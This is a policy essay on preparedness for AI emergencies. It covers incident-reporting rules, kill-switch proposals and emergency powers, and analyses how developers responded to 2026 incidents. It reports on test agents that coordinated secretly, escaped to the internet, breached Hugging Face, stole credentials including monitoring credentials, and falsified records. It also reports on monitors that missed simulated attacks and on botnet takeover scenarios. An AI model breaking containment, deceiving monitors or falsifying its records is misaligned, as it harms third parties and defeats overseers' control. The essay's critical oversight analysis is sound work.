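The task force has done most on reporting. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, traces this work to October, when Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The task force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it assigned Emil Michael, the official in charge of defence research, to design a reporting process. The federal guidance telling companies to notify the government came out one day after he got the job. On 12 November he was still describing progress on national reporting standards, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

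MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported that Clayton told a television interviewer that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat". He was considering mandatory reporting, but the task force did not yet have a rule to enforce when it warned companies that it would not tolerate delays. Companies may comply anyway, because the federal government is a large customer. Earlier in 2026, after a dispute over military use, it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and told agencies to stop using the company's products.

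The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some legal risks when they share information about digital threats, was due to expire in December 2026. If it lapsed, a bank's lawyers might well advise against telling anyone about an attack until they had studied the consequences.

### How fast companies must report

Some states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to tell the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit, and Illinois's SB 315 also requires reporting.

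In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and serious cybersecurity breaches within five, with longer deadlines for other harms. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a company not to report.

Zhang and colleagues write that California's 24-hour rule lets the state mount a rapid emergency response. The rule does give officials the information sooner, and the Office of Emergency Services also coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes, so it has command centres and trained staff. But SB 53 neither gives the office the power to stop a model nor requires the office to plan for one that nobody can stop.

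Suppose an AI system is spreading between computers and the number of infected machines doubles every six hours. The number will be 16 times as large after 24 hours, about 4,000 times as large after 72 hours, and about a million times as large after five days, unless the system runs out of vulnerable machines. Companies can report well before the five-day deadline, and a responsible one would, but a government that plans around that deadline will be too late for an event like this.

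The reporting deadline also starts to run only when the developer knows of an incident, so shortening it would not help while the developer is unaware. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, companies disclosed other incidents in which agents had broken out of their tests. CNA reported that these disclosures often came weeks or months after the incidents, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found the problem.

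The table shows what the main measures provide. None of them comes with a published budget for responding to an AI catastrophe.

| Measure | Power over a company or its model | Deadline | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal guidance | None | None that binds anyone | The companies |
| White House accord | None | Auditors by the end of 2026, committee by 31 January 2027 | The companies and their auditors |
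| Super Intelligence Force | None of its own | Recommendations in February 2027 | Serving officials and outside advisers |
| California's SB 53 | Fines | Reports within 24 hours in the gravest cases | The state's emergency office receives reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Fines, from January 2027 | Reports within 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model, and fines | Reports within two days in the gravest cases | The European Commission's AI Office |
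| China's emergency guide for AI services | None of its own | Separate rules set the deadlines | Service providers, with the existing emergency system behind them |
| United Kingdom | General emergency powers only | None specific to AI developers | The AI Security Institute tests models |

### Power over a model

The European Commission has the clearest legal power. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test a model. If it finds a serious risk, it can tell the company to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

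European regulators have some experience of this kind of order. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. The order worked because the company cooperated and ran the service on computers it controlled. It also concerned privacy, and nobody's safety depended on how quickly OpenAI obeyed. The Commission's power would probably work in similar circumstances, but it could not retrieve copies of a model that people had already downloaded or stolen. A company could also withdraw a model from Europe and keep running it in America.

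Britain's AI Security Institute, a public body, has the technical skill to examine frontier models but no legal power to stop one. In September 2026 the government rejected calls for a kill switch, a mechanism for shutting AI systems down in an emergency. The headline of Hale's (2026) TechRadar article on the decision, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, suggests that a British switch would do little about systems that American companies run elsewhere. That is a fair objection to relying on one, but a switch that covered only British data centres might still help in an incident there.

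China has added AI to a much older system for managing emergencies. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes and infectious diseases as subjects for "mass monitoring and prevention". That September a national standards committee issued a guide to emergencies involving generative AI services. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and sets out measures for every phase from preparation to recovery. Its examples include AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. Since November 2025, China's internet regulator has also required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, a much shorter deadline than American and European rules for AI set.

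The Chinese government can mobilize people and supplies quickly through its emergency system, which would matter if an AI-driven attack cut off water or electricity. That ability has little to do with finding an AI running on computers in several countries. Listing AI incidents alongside earthquakes could therefore become what Clarke called an apparent affinity, because the comparison is reasonable for relief work but poor for regaining control of the AI.

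Containing an AI system across borders would require governments to cooperate. Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 that AI needed safety measures, iDNES.cz reported, and Washington announced a channel for the two governments to discuss AI incidents. The channel could stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI system for a deliberate attack. Its value will depend on who answers and whether they can share useful information without first consulting their superiors.

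### Experience and practice

These measures have mixed results on the tests for judging a plan before a disaster. Governments have relevant experience of the damage AI might cause, because they have restored electricity after cyberattacks and contained disease outbreaks, but they have almost no relevant experience of losing control of an AI.

Most of the reporting rules work only if the developer notices the incident, understands it and can reach the authorities. An attack that disabled telephones or email might also prevent the developer from reporting it, much as the earthquake cut off Fukushima's emergency centre. The American guidance is better in one respect, because the agencies warn companies to protect the monitoring systems themselves.

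Governments have held some exercises. In 2024 CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, ran two discussion exercises with companies on AI security incidents, and in January 2025 it published a playbook for sharing information voluntarily. The exercises gave participants useful practice in talking to one another. In June 2026 the House Rules Committee (2026) published a proposed amendment that would require exercises and wargames on crises caused by advanced AI, and government response plans. Its sponsors evidently thought adequate versions of these did not yet exist.

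A poor review seldom has consequences. Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, and federal measures since then have been voluntary too. Under a June executive order, for example, developers can choose to submit powerful new models for a 30-day government review before release (Government Executive, 2026). California and the EU can fine companies that breach their duties, but governments face no fines for lacking a plan.

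### Researchers who looked for a plan

*AI Emergency Preparedness*, a 2024 paper by Akash Wasil and three co-authors, examines whether the American government could detect and respond to three emergencies. In one, a foreign power steals a powerful model. In another, users get around a public model's safeguards and develop biological weapons. The third, which the paper describes in most detail, is a loss of control inside an AI company.

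In that scenario, a company's previous model had made its research two or three times faster, and a new one makes it about ten times faster. Tests suggest that the new model is close to being able to deceive its developers reliably and might soon break out of the company's secure systems and copy itself to another data centre. The company uses the model for research anyway because it fears that a less careful competitor will do so first. A few employees are alarmed, but they don't know whom in government to tell or whether anyone would take them seriously. Officials have heard of the danger but give it a lower priority than China.

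Wasil and his co-authors argue that a plausible threat deserves preparation even without scientific agreement about its likelihood, which is possibilistic thinking in Clarke's sense. They do not claim that their scenario will happen. Its details are weak evidence of what will happen because it rests on contested assumptions, such as that AI could greatly accelerate AI research. But an employee not knowing whom to call, as in the scenario, would be a problem in almost any AI emergency.

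They recommended regular government interviews with employees at AI companies, a hotline with trained staff, resident inspectors, a dedicated emergency unit, drills, and formal response plans with triggers for using them. By December 2026 the government had begun work on the reporting channel and had a task force that might propose the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily promised to admit independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, which is close to having resident inspectors. The federal guidance still lacked the recommended triggers and response plans.

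In 2025, RAND's researchers could not find a threshold for an emergency response. The federal definition of a control incident now partly provides one, since a company can compare an event with it. But the definition covers anything from a minor breach of test rules to an agent attacking a hospital, and it doesn't set the point at which officials should take over from the company. Somebody would still have to decide that during the emergency, possibly with only the company's account to go on.

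Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about China. They found its emergency framework well established but its preparations for an AI catastrophe underdeveloped, because existing rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems. They recommend compulsory testing for catastrophic risks and compulsory frontier safety policies, but these would not help much with rescue and recovery, the phases in which a government would have to act on its own.

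Two campaigners with very different proposals also assumed there was no adequate defence yet. In December, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) urged the new task force to create one.

### "Something to stop them"

In April 2026 Trump told Fox Business that there "should be" a kill switch for AI, but he did not explain how it would work or who would control it, according to Financial Express' *Donald Trump proposes a 'kill switch' for AI* (2026). By September he sounded more confident, saying that people would "always have something to stop them", which he described as "a little gear".

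Scribner (2026) examined the claim for Axios in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* and reported that no red button can shut off AI. Companies can turn off individual servers, but powerful systems run on many computers at once, and researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Trump was apparently joking about a robot, so it would be unfair to treat his remark as a plan, but he was still promising the public a kind of control that his government did not have.

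Other officials were more careful. In November, after outages at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN, Clayton said an investigation had found no cyberattack. Vice President JD Vance said that "we don't see a crisis coming down" but that the government had to prepare for everything. Giella (2026) reported both statements in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*.

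Partial off switches exist. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells a product that lets a business halt a single AI agent or, in an emergency, the business's whole account. It works by blocking the credentials, such as passwords and access keys, that the agent needs. This can stop an agent that depends on those credentials, but it may not stop one that has stolen others.

In 2024 the think tank CNAS proposed designing each AI chip to work only with a valid licence. A hidden copy of a model would then eventually have no computers to run on. This would address the hardest part of the problem, which is that responders may not know where a copy is. But the protections in today's chips would need to be stronger to withstand sophisticated attackers, and every country with access to advanced chips would have to cooperate. The scheme would also not affect unlicensed chips already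 in use.

Any off switch depends on somebody noticing the danger. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running the monitors on them ten times. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten runs, and the monitors reliably caught only eight. Anthropic designed these attacks to be hard to spot, so the results are weak evidence of how often monitoring would miss ordinary misbehaviour. But they suggest that a capable system might act for some time before anyone thought of switching it off.

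Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates thought the debate showed "how nontechnical various people are", because AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down. He preferred mandatory monitoring. If he is right about present systems, developers could already comply with a shutdown order, and the remaining problem is whether anyone has the authority to give one.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026 (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep a way to shut them down, and would authorize the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence to intervene if a system was causing harm. Naming three officials could cause delay unless they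 agree beforehand who decides. In September the Senate blocked a separate bill by the Republican senator John Kennedy that would have required developers to install an emergency shutdown.

Neither bill had become law by December. In the Congress that meets in January 2027, Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and up to 290 in the House, so they would need 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin, who favours stronger regulation, thought in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that incident reporting and kill switches might attract that much support, though he was not sure.

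ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* calls for regular drills, such as shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months. It compares this to the hourly test messages on the hotline between Washington and Moscow. A drill like that would be expensive, but it would show which hospitals and banks could not manage without AI, and whether companies obeyed the order. It would reveal much less about a system that was hiding, because everyone would know where the computers in the drill were.

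### Emergency powers as a danger

A government without a detailed plan may still have broad legal powers. For example, section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets an American president close communications facilities during a war or threat of war. Congress wrote the section for radio stations and telephone lines, long before AI.

In October 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that loosely drafted emergency laws could themselves cause harm. Many American states wrote theirs for floods, fires and enemy attacks, and define a disaster broadly enough to include almost any man-made event that threatens life or property. These laws often let a governor who has declared an emergency suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. Fear of AI might encourage governors to use these powers before any real emergency, or to keep them afterwards.

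Cato's main evidence comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Michigan's supreme court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and in 2021 Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them. These limits arrived after governors had already used the powers. For AI, Cato wants legislatures to set the rules in advance:

- A governor should need objective findings, for instance from a technical body independent of the company involved.
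- A declaration should lapse within a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature approves it.
- Each renewal should require a new vote and new evidence.
- The law should list which powers apply to AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping, such as seizing property.

The time limits are sensible and would do little to hinder the response to a real emergency. Cato says its reforms would still allow governors to act in the first hours. That is true of the time limits but less clear for the requirement of independent findings. In an incident inside an AI company, the company may be the only party with evidence for the first day, and Cato thinks a company's warning should not be enough by itself. A legislature could allow a very short declaration, perhaps 48 hours, based on the company's warning alone while independent experts check it.

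Excluding the seizure of property is a harder choice, because a governor might need that power if the owner of a data centre refused to disconnect a dangerous system. A narrow power to disconnect particular computers, with compensation and a quick hearing before a judge, would cover this case without letting a governor take over whatever seemed useful.

The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes the more extreme argument that a compulsory switch would cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. The prediction is overconfident, but a switch that could disable AI services across a country would be an attractive target for an enemy, and officials could also use it by mistake. The more hospitals and electricity companies rely on AI, the more damage a false alarm would do. The choice of who can use the switch therefore matters as much as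 how it works. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall identifies that choice as one of the open questions.

British law already contains some of the limits that Cato wants. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations on almost any subject, but the regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers must also be satisfied that existing laws would not work or would take too long. A government could use the Act to order a data centre to shut down, but it would still need engineers who know which machines to disconnect. In 2020, ministers chose to use other laws to deal with COVID-19.

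## How response plans performed in the AI incidents of 2026

In several incidents in 2026, AI developers' models broke into other organizations' computers or reached the internet without permission. None came near the death toll or damage of an AI catastrophe, but they partly tested the companies' response plans, because each incident required a company to notice a problem, decide what to do, stop it and tell the people affected. The best documented is the attack on Hugging Face in July.

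### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. To see their full ability, it had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products use. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 joined the attack.

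An experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring software worked. OpenAI later found that the attack had not improved their scores.

The agents entered the systems that run Hugging Face's public service early on Saturday 11 July. Over the next two days they ran their own code on 41 servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of source code. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

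Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had worked out that autonomous AI agents were responsible but did not know which model they used. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, OpenAI's security software flagged unusual activity on the company's systems. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably the attackers and told the public on 21 July. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face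 systems, companies say*.

### Four warnings

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, which dates each sign of trouble. The alert on 19 July was at least the fourth.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What staff did | Time until agents entered Hugging Face's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents getting online without permission | Work continued | About six weeks |
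| 27 June | Security software flagged activity that responders traced to a message board | Let the test continue | 14 days |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Rebuilt the service and resumed tests on 7 July | 6 days |
| 19 July | Security software flagged unusual use of internal accounts | Stopped the tests | None (agents had entered 8 days earlier) |

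To be in time, a response must finish before the harm becomes irreversible. Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials, but it could not take back copied source code. The agents regained internet access just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July and downloaded the code almost exactly five days later. OpenAI's alert came more than six days after that, so the delay in detection alone made the response too late.

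OpenAI had detected the activity by 27 June, more than two weeks before the agents took the code. On 19 July, staff needed less than six hours to start stopping the tests. OpenAI had the time and the means to act in June, but on-call staff decided that they did not need to.

That decision was harder to make than it looks in hindsight. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack systems, so a responder could mistake an alarm for a sign that the test was going normally. Stopping one run also might not have been enough, because OpenAI could have kept testing the same model.

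It is harder to excuse how little the warnings spread within OpenAI. Responders had traced the message board on 27 June, but the leaders handling the incident on 5 July did not understand that it existed or why it mattered. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet early the next morning. Gruetzemacher had warned against reconnecting too soon.

Even on 19 July the response was slow compared with the agents. The alert came at 12:03 and staff began stopping tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring software. Under the thirty-minute rule that OpenAI adopted later, staff would have had until 12:33 to pause the activity if the alert had reached them at once, but they would first have had to identify the test responsible.

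OpenAI was not entirely consistent about how much blame to accept. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response," but in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, it wrote that they "should have" done so.

### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI had published its framework in late May, around the time its staff first saw the message board. It is unclear how fully the framework covered the experimental model. OpenAI applies it to models it has released and, "in some cases," to models it uses internally, where the danger is that they evade human oversight.

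The framework lists automated monitoring and reports from employees as ways to detect an incident. Both worked to some extent. Employees noticed the message board in May, and software raised an alarm in June. But OpenAI's more advanced monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, were not running on these tests.

The next promise was to judge how serious an incident is and tell the right teams, which OpenAI did badly before the attack. The framework also did not specify who could order a stop. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. A reader of the published text could have noticed in May that it didn't specify who could order a stop, but could not have known whether the private plan did.

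OpenAI did better after 20 July. In the framework, it had promised to make legally required reports to the authorities and any other contact that seemed "advisable". It contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the connection and told the public a day later. It had also promised to investigate the cause and, "if needed", to review what it had learned. It published a report of nearly 40 pages and let outside researchers examine more than a thousand records of what the agents had done.

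OpenAI's framework is so vague that it is hard to say whether the company broke it. OpenAI promised to contain incidents "if necessary", so it could decide on 27 June that containment was unnecessary and still have followed its plan. An airport's emergency plan is easier to check, because an operator whose fire engines stayed in the station during an emergency would have broken it.

### How much outsiders could check

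METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but accepted free use of its models for the analysis. Their review covered how the agents behaved, not OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies, so the account of the missed warnings relies mostly on OpenAI's own statements. That account is fairly credible because it embarrasses the company.

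OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions had been removed. It acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its judgement calls on drafting and redaction. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted companies to give investigators the access and independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

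According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outsiders to establish whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR also suggests quicker, narrower ones to give the public the basic facts.

OpenAI wrote that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, the team could have responded in time, provided it believed the alarm. But this claim needs checking. OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident, so a good result on the same events is weak evidence about the next one. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated, which is a bad sign for any monitor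 that relies on such records.

OpenAI corrected its public account as it learned more. Dubach notes that the company later reported limited use of four accounts on other companies' services. He argues that such corrections are healthy as long as companies date them and explain what changed.

### Hugging Face's own response

Hugging Face had to contain the attack without knowing who was behind it. Its monitoring, which uses AI to separate real threats from routine noise, detected the intrusion. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials, but they cut off access too late to protect the source code. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

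Hugging Face staff had also not planned for commercial AI models refusing to process the attacker's commands. They wanted the models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from a hacker. Hugging Face switched to an open model on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours. It said this work would usually take days.

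A smaller organization might not have had the computers or the expertise to do that. Developers could reduce the problem by approving hospitals, utilities and other likely victims in advance to use a version of their models that will help with this kind of work. Promising this would be more useful than a general commitment to contain incidents.

### Slower notice elsewhere

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Google also disclosed a breach. Anthropic's disclosure, on 30 July, concerned three organizations, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The tests had been set up wrongly and dated back to April.

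These announcements came close together, which suggests that the attack on Hugging Face prompted other companies to search their records. It is good that they looked and published what they found. But a company that discovers an April break-in in July did not have working detection in April, whatever it promised in its framework.

The longest known delay involved a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access happened on 18 June, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September.

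| Incident | Event | Notice | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July | 9 days |
| Access to the Medicare portal | 18 June | Australian government told on 10 September | 84 days |
| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests | From April | Public told on 30 July | At least three months for the earliest |
| OpenAI agent on the internet | 20 September | Public told by 25 September | At most 5 days |

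Nine days was too long for Hugging Face, but the company had detected the attack itself and lacked only the attacker's name. Officials who did not know about the Medicare access could not look for damage or warn anyone. After an 84-day delay, a response could come in time only if the harm took at least that long to become irreversible, and few serious harms are that slow. California's ordinary reporting deadline is 15 days.

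### The incident of 20 September

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got onto the internet without permission and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). This time OpenAI's monitoring caught it, and the company stopped the run. It then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model.

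This response went much better than the one in July. OpenAI acted on an early sign and paused far more work than the run that caused the problem. The new monitoring and escalation rules probably helped, although the company was also under close scrutiny by then, with state attorneys general investigating the July attack. Prevention had failed again despite two months of work on the barriers.

### OpenAI's pauses

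In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, OpenAI described how it had earlier withdrawn a model built for long tasks from internal use after the model failed in ways that existing tests had missed. It restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI needed nine days after discovering that its models were responsible to shut down every version it knew of, although they were on its own computers and nobody obstructed it. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with that family of experimental models had stopped. On 25 July the company halted all training and use of the main model responsible, and on 29 July it shut down another version that staff had since identified.

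On 7 August OpenAI slowed the development of Astra until it had suitable safeguards. A White House official said the company had told the administration voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's own policy required it to slow down, so the company kept a published promise even though this delayed the model. The delay was short, and the release began on 3 September, according to *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) by the French news agency AFP.

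On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, models learn from rewards. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and tests continued.

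Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that what matters is whether companies give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long the delay. Axios noted that nothing guarantees they will. OpenAI chose when each pause began and ended, and no outsider had to agree that the work was safe to resume.

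The pauses are still good evidence that OpenAI will stop some profitable work when it is worried. Business Standard reported that the company said the September pause hurt it competitively. But the pauses mainly delayed research. No incident in 2026 tested whether OpenAI would cut off a model that hospitals, banks and government departments were using. Doing that would hurt the company much more than the pauses did, and could itself cause harm.

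OpenAI has also improved its ability to stop models and reported in November that it could stop an internal research job within 35 seconds, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026).

### Small incidents as evidence

A company's success in a small incident is only weak evidence that it could handle a catastrophe. In July the agents were running on OpenAI's computers, so the company could end the attack by stopping its own tests. METR's findings suggest that the agents were trying to get a better score, and that escaping a shutdown was not their main aim. A company would not have these advantages against a stolen model or one that was trying to keep running.

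The known incidents are also a biased sample. Companies can report only what they or somebody else noticed, and a system good enough at hiding would not appear in the table. Even without that bias, four incidents are very few. If a company contained all four, its true failure rate could still be about half, by the same arithmetic used for years without a disaster.

The companies contained the year's incidents almost entirely by themselves, so the incidents tested governments very little. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July, but its own staff had already cut off the agents. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the week of 24 August, which may help to establish blame but is not emergency response.

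Small incidents reveal something about how a company would handle a large one, because the first steps of a response are much the same at any size. Somebody has to notice the alarm, believe it and have the authority to act. A company that could not get a warning to the right people in two weeks, when its phones worked and nobody was dying, would probably struggle to do so during an attack on the power grid.

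Failure in a small event is therefore stronger evidence than success. Suppose, for illustration, that a company able to manage a large event would handle a small one well 90% of the time, and that a company unable to manage a large event would handle a small one well 60% of the time. An observer who initially thinks the two equally likely should put the chance that the company can manage a large event at 60% after a success and 20% after a failure. The July response went wrong before the attack and fairly well after it, so it is evidence both for and against the ability to manage a large event.

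A company can also fix the weaknesses that a small incident exposes. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a "major warning shot" and feared that it might be the last such warning. OpenAI used the same phrase, and within weeks it changed its monitoring, its rules for pausing and its research environment. Alyeska, by contrast, had cut its spill response team after years without a major spill. The September incident is some evidence that OpenAI's changes helped, though only inside its own research systems.

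## The argument that AI catastrophe plans are fantasy documents

OpenAI could improve its rules after the attack on Hugging Face because the damage was small. A catastrophe might not leave anyone that chance. A critic who knew Clarke's work could therefore argue that AI companies and governments, like the oil companies in Alaska, have been writing fantasy documents. No critic seems to have published that argument at any length. The version below is a reconstruction that combines Clarke's definition with the nearest published criticisms of AI safety policies:

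1. Nobody could control some AI catastrophes once they were under way.
2. Published plans claim or imply that somebody could.
3. Nobody has relevant experience to support that claim.
4. The plans serve to reassure regulators, investors and the public.
5. Regulators and the public should therefore not count the plans as a reason to let development proceed.

The claims about promises, experience and reassurance come directly from Clarke's definition. The conclusion goes beyond that definition, because a person could agree that a plan is a fantasy and still want AI development to continue for other reasons.

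### Catastrophes beyond anyone's control

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), by Manuel Alfonseca and five co-authors, argues mathematically that people could not control a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. It builds on Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a procedure could tell whether any program would harm people. Someone could then take an arbitrary program, run it inside a sealed simulation, and add an instruction to do something harmful as soon as the program finishes. The combined program does harm only if the original one stops, so the procedure would reveal whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

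This rules out a test that works for every program, but engineers only have to assess particular programs, and they can refuse to run one they don't understand. Alfonseca and his co-authors acknowledge that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety, though they doubt that doing the same with a superintelligence would be justified. The proof is also about predicting harm, and a technician can switch off a computer without knowing what it was about to do.

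Alarmed by the agents that attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even then, defenders could disconnect and repair machines, so the loss of control might cause years of disruption without being permanent.

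The critic's first claim is true if even one uncontrollable catastrophe is possible, and few people would deny that one is. It is much less clear how many of the likelier AI disasters would be uncontrollable.

### What the plans promise

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, 2025) comes closest to accusing developers of claiming more control than they have. It reviews the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), known for its view that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, published the review as its authors' personal opinion.

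Collman and colleagues wanted each company to estimate the chance that it would fail to anticipate a dangerous ability, detect one, or provide adequate protection. They also wanted an estimate of the danger that would remain after all the protections. None of the five policies set out a way to produce such numbers.

Collman and colleagues also marked places where a company had left out its uncertainty. For example, where Google DeepMind described its protections for models that "pose risks of severe harm", they inserted "we assess to" before "pose". A test can prove that a model is able to do something, but not that it is unable. Without the added words, the company implies that its tests would catch every dangerous model.

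The review gives the critic limited support. It covers policies published up to March 2025, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all replaced theirs since. It is also mostly about prevention. The oil industry is an unfortunate choice of model too. Collman and colleagues praise oil companies for formally recording known risks and investigating accidents to find unknown ones, but BP had recorded the risk of a blowout far larger than the one it suffered and still claimed it could collect the oil.

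Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, deals more directly with response. He argues that current approaches to governing AI assume control will hold and make little provision for its failure, which he calls a "robustness gap". In his view, developers have clear internal triggers for adding protections but no agreed response to events that cross company boundaries or fit no category. One of his examples is a model that copies itself out of a company's systems but fails to improve itself, so that nobody knows how serious the situation is.

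However, a company can assume that its prevention will work without promising that it could manage a disaster. Clarke's term applies only to documents that make such a promise, and the main safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contain nothing like Alyeska's pledge to recover 65% of the oil. The closest statements are OpenAI's vague undertaking to contain incidents and, among politicians, Trump's assurance that people would always have something to stop AI. The critic's second claim is therefore the weakest of the five, at least for developers. A reader might still infer from a long safety policy that somebody has a response ready, but the reader would be partly responsible for that mistake.

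### Relevant experience

Mengesha thinks AI planners can learn from nuclear safety, public health and cybersecurity. Countries already report certain outbreaks under international rules with deadlines, and nuclear regulators share a standard scale for describing accidents. These arrangements help people exchange information quickly without first arguing about definitions, but they don't give anybody a way to stop an AI system. Mengesha also points out that the older fields built their abilities over decades of practice, whereas AI planners would need theirs before the first disaster.

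The closest experience to losing control of an AI is probably the fight against criminal botnets. In January 2021, police from eight countries seized the servers that controlled Emotet, one of the largest botnets. They then used its own update system to remove the software from infected machines, but Emotet was back by November.

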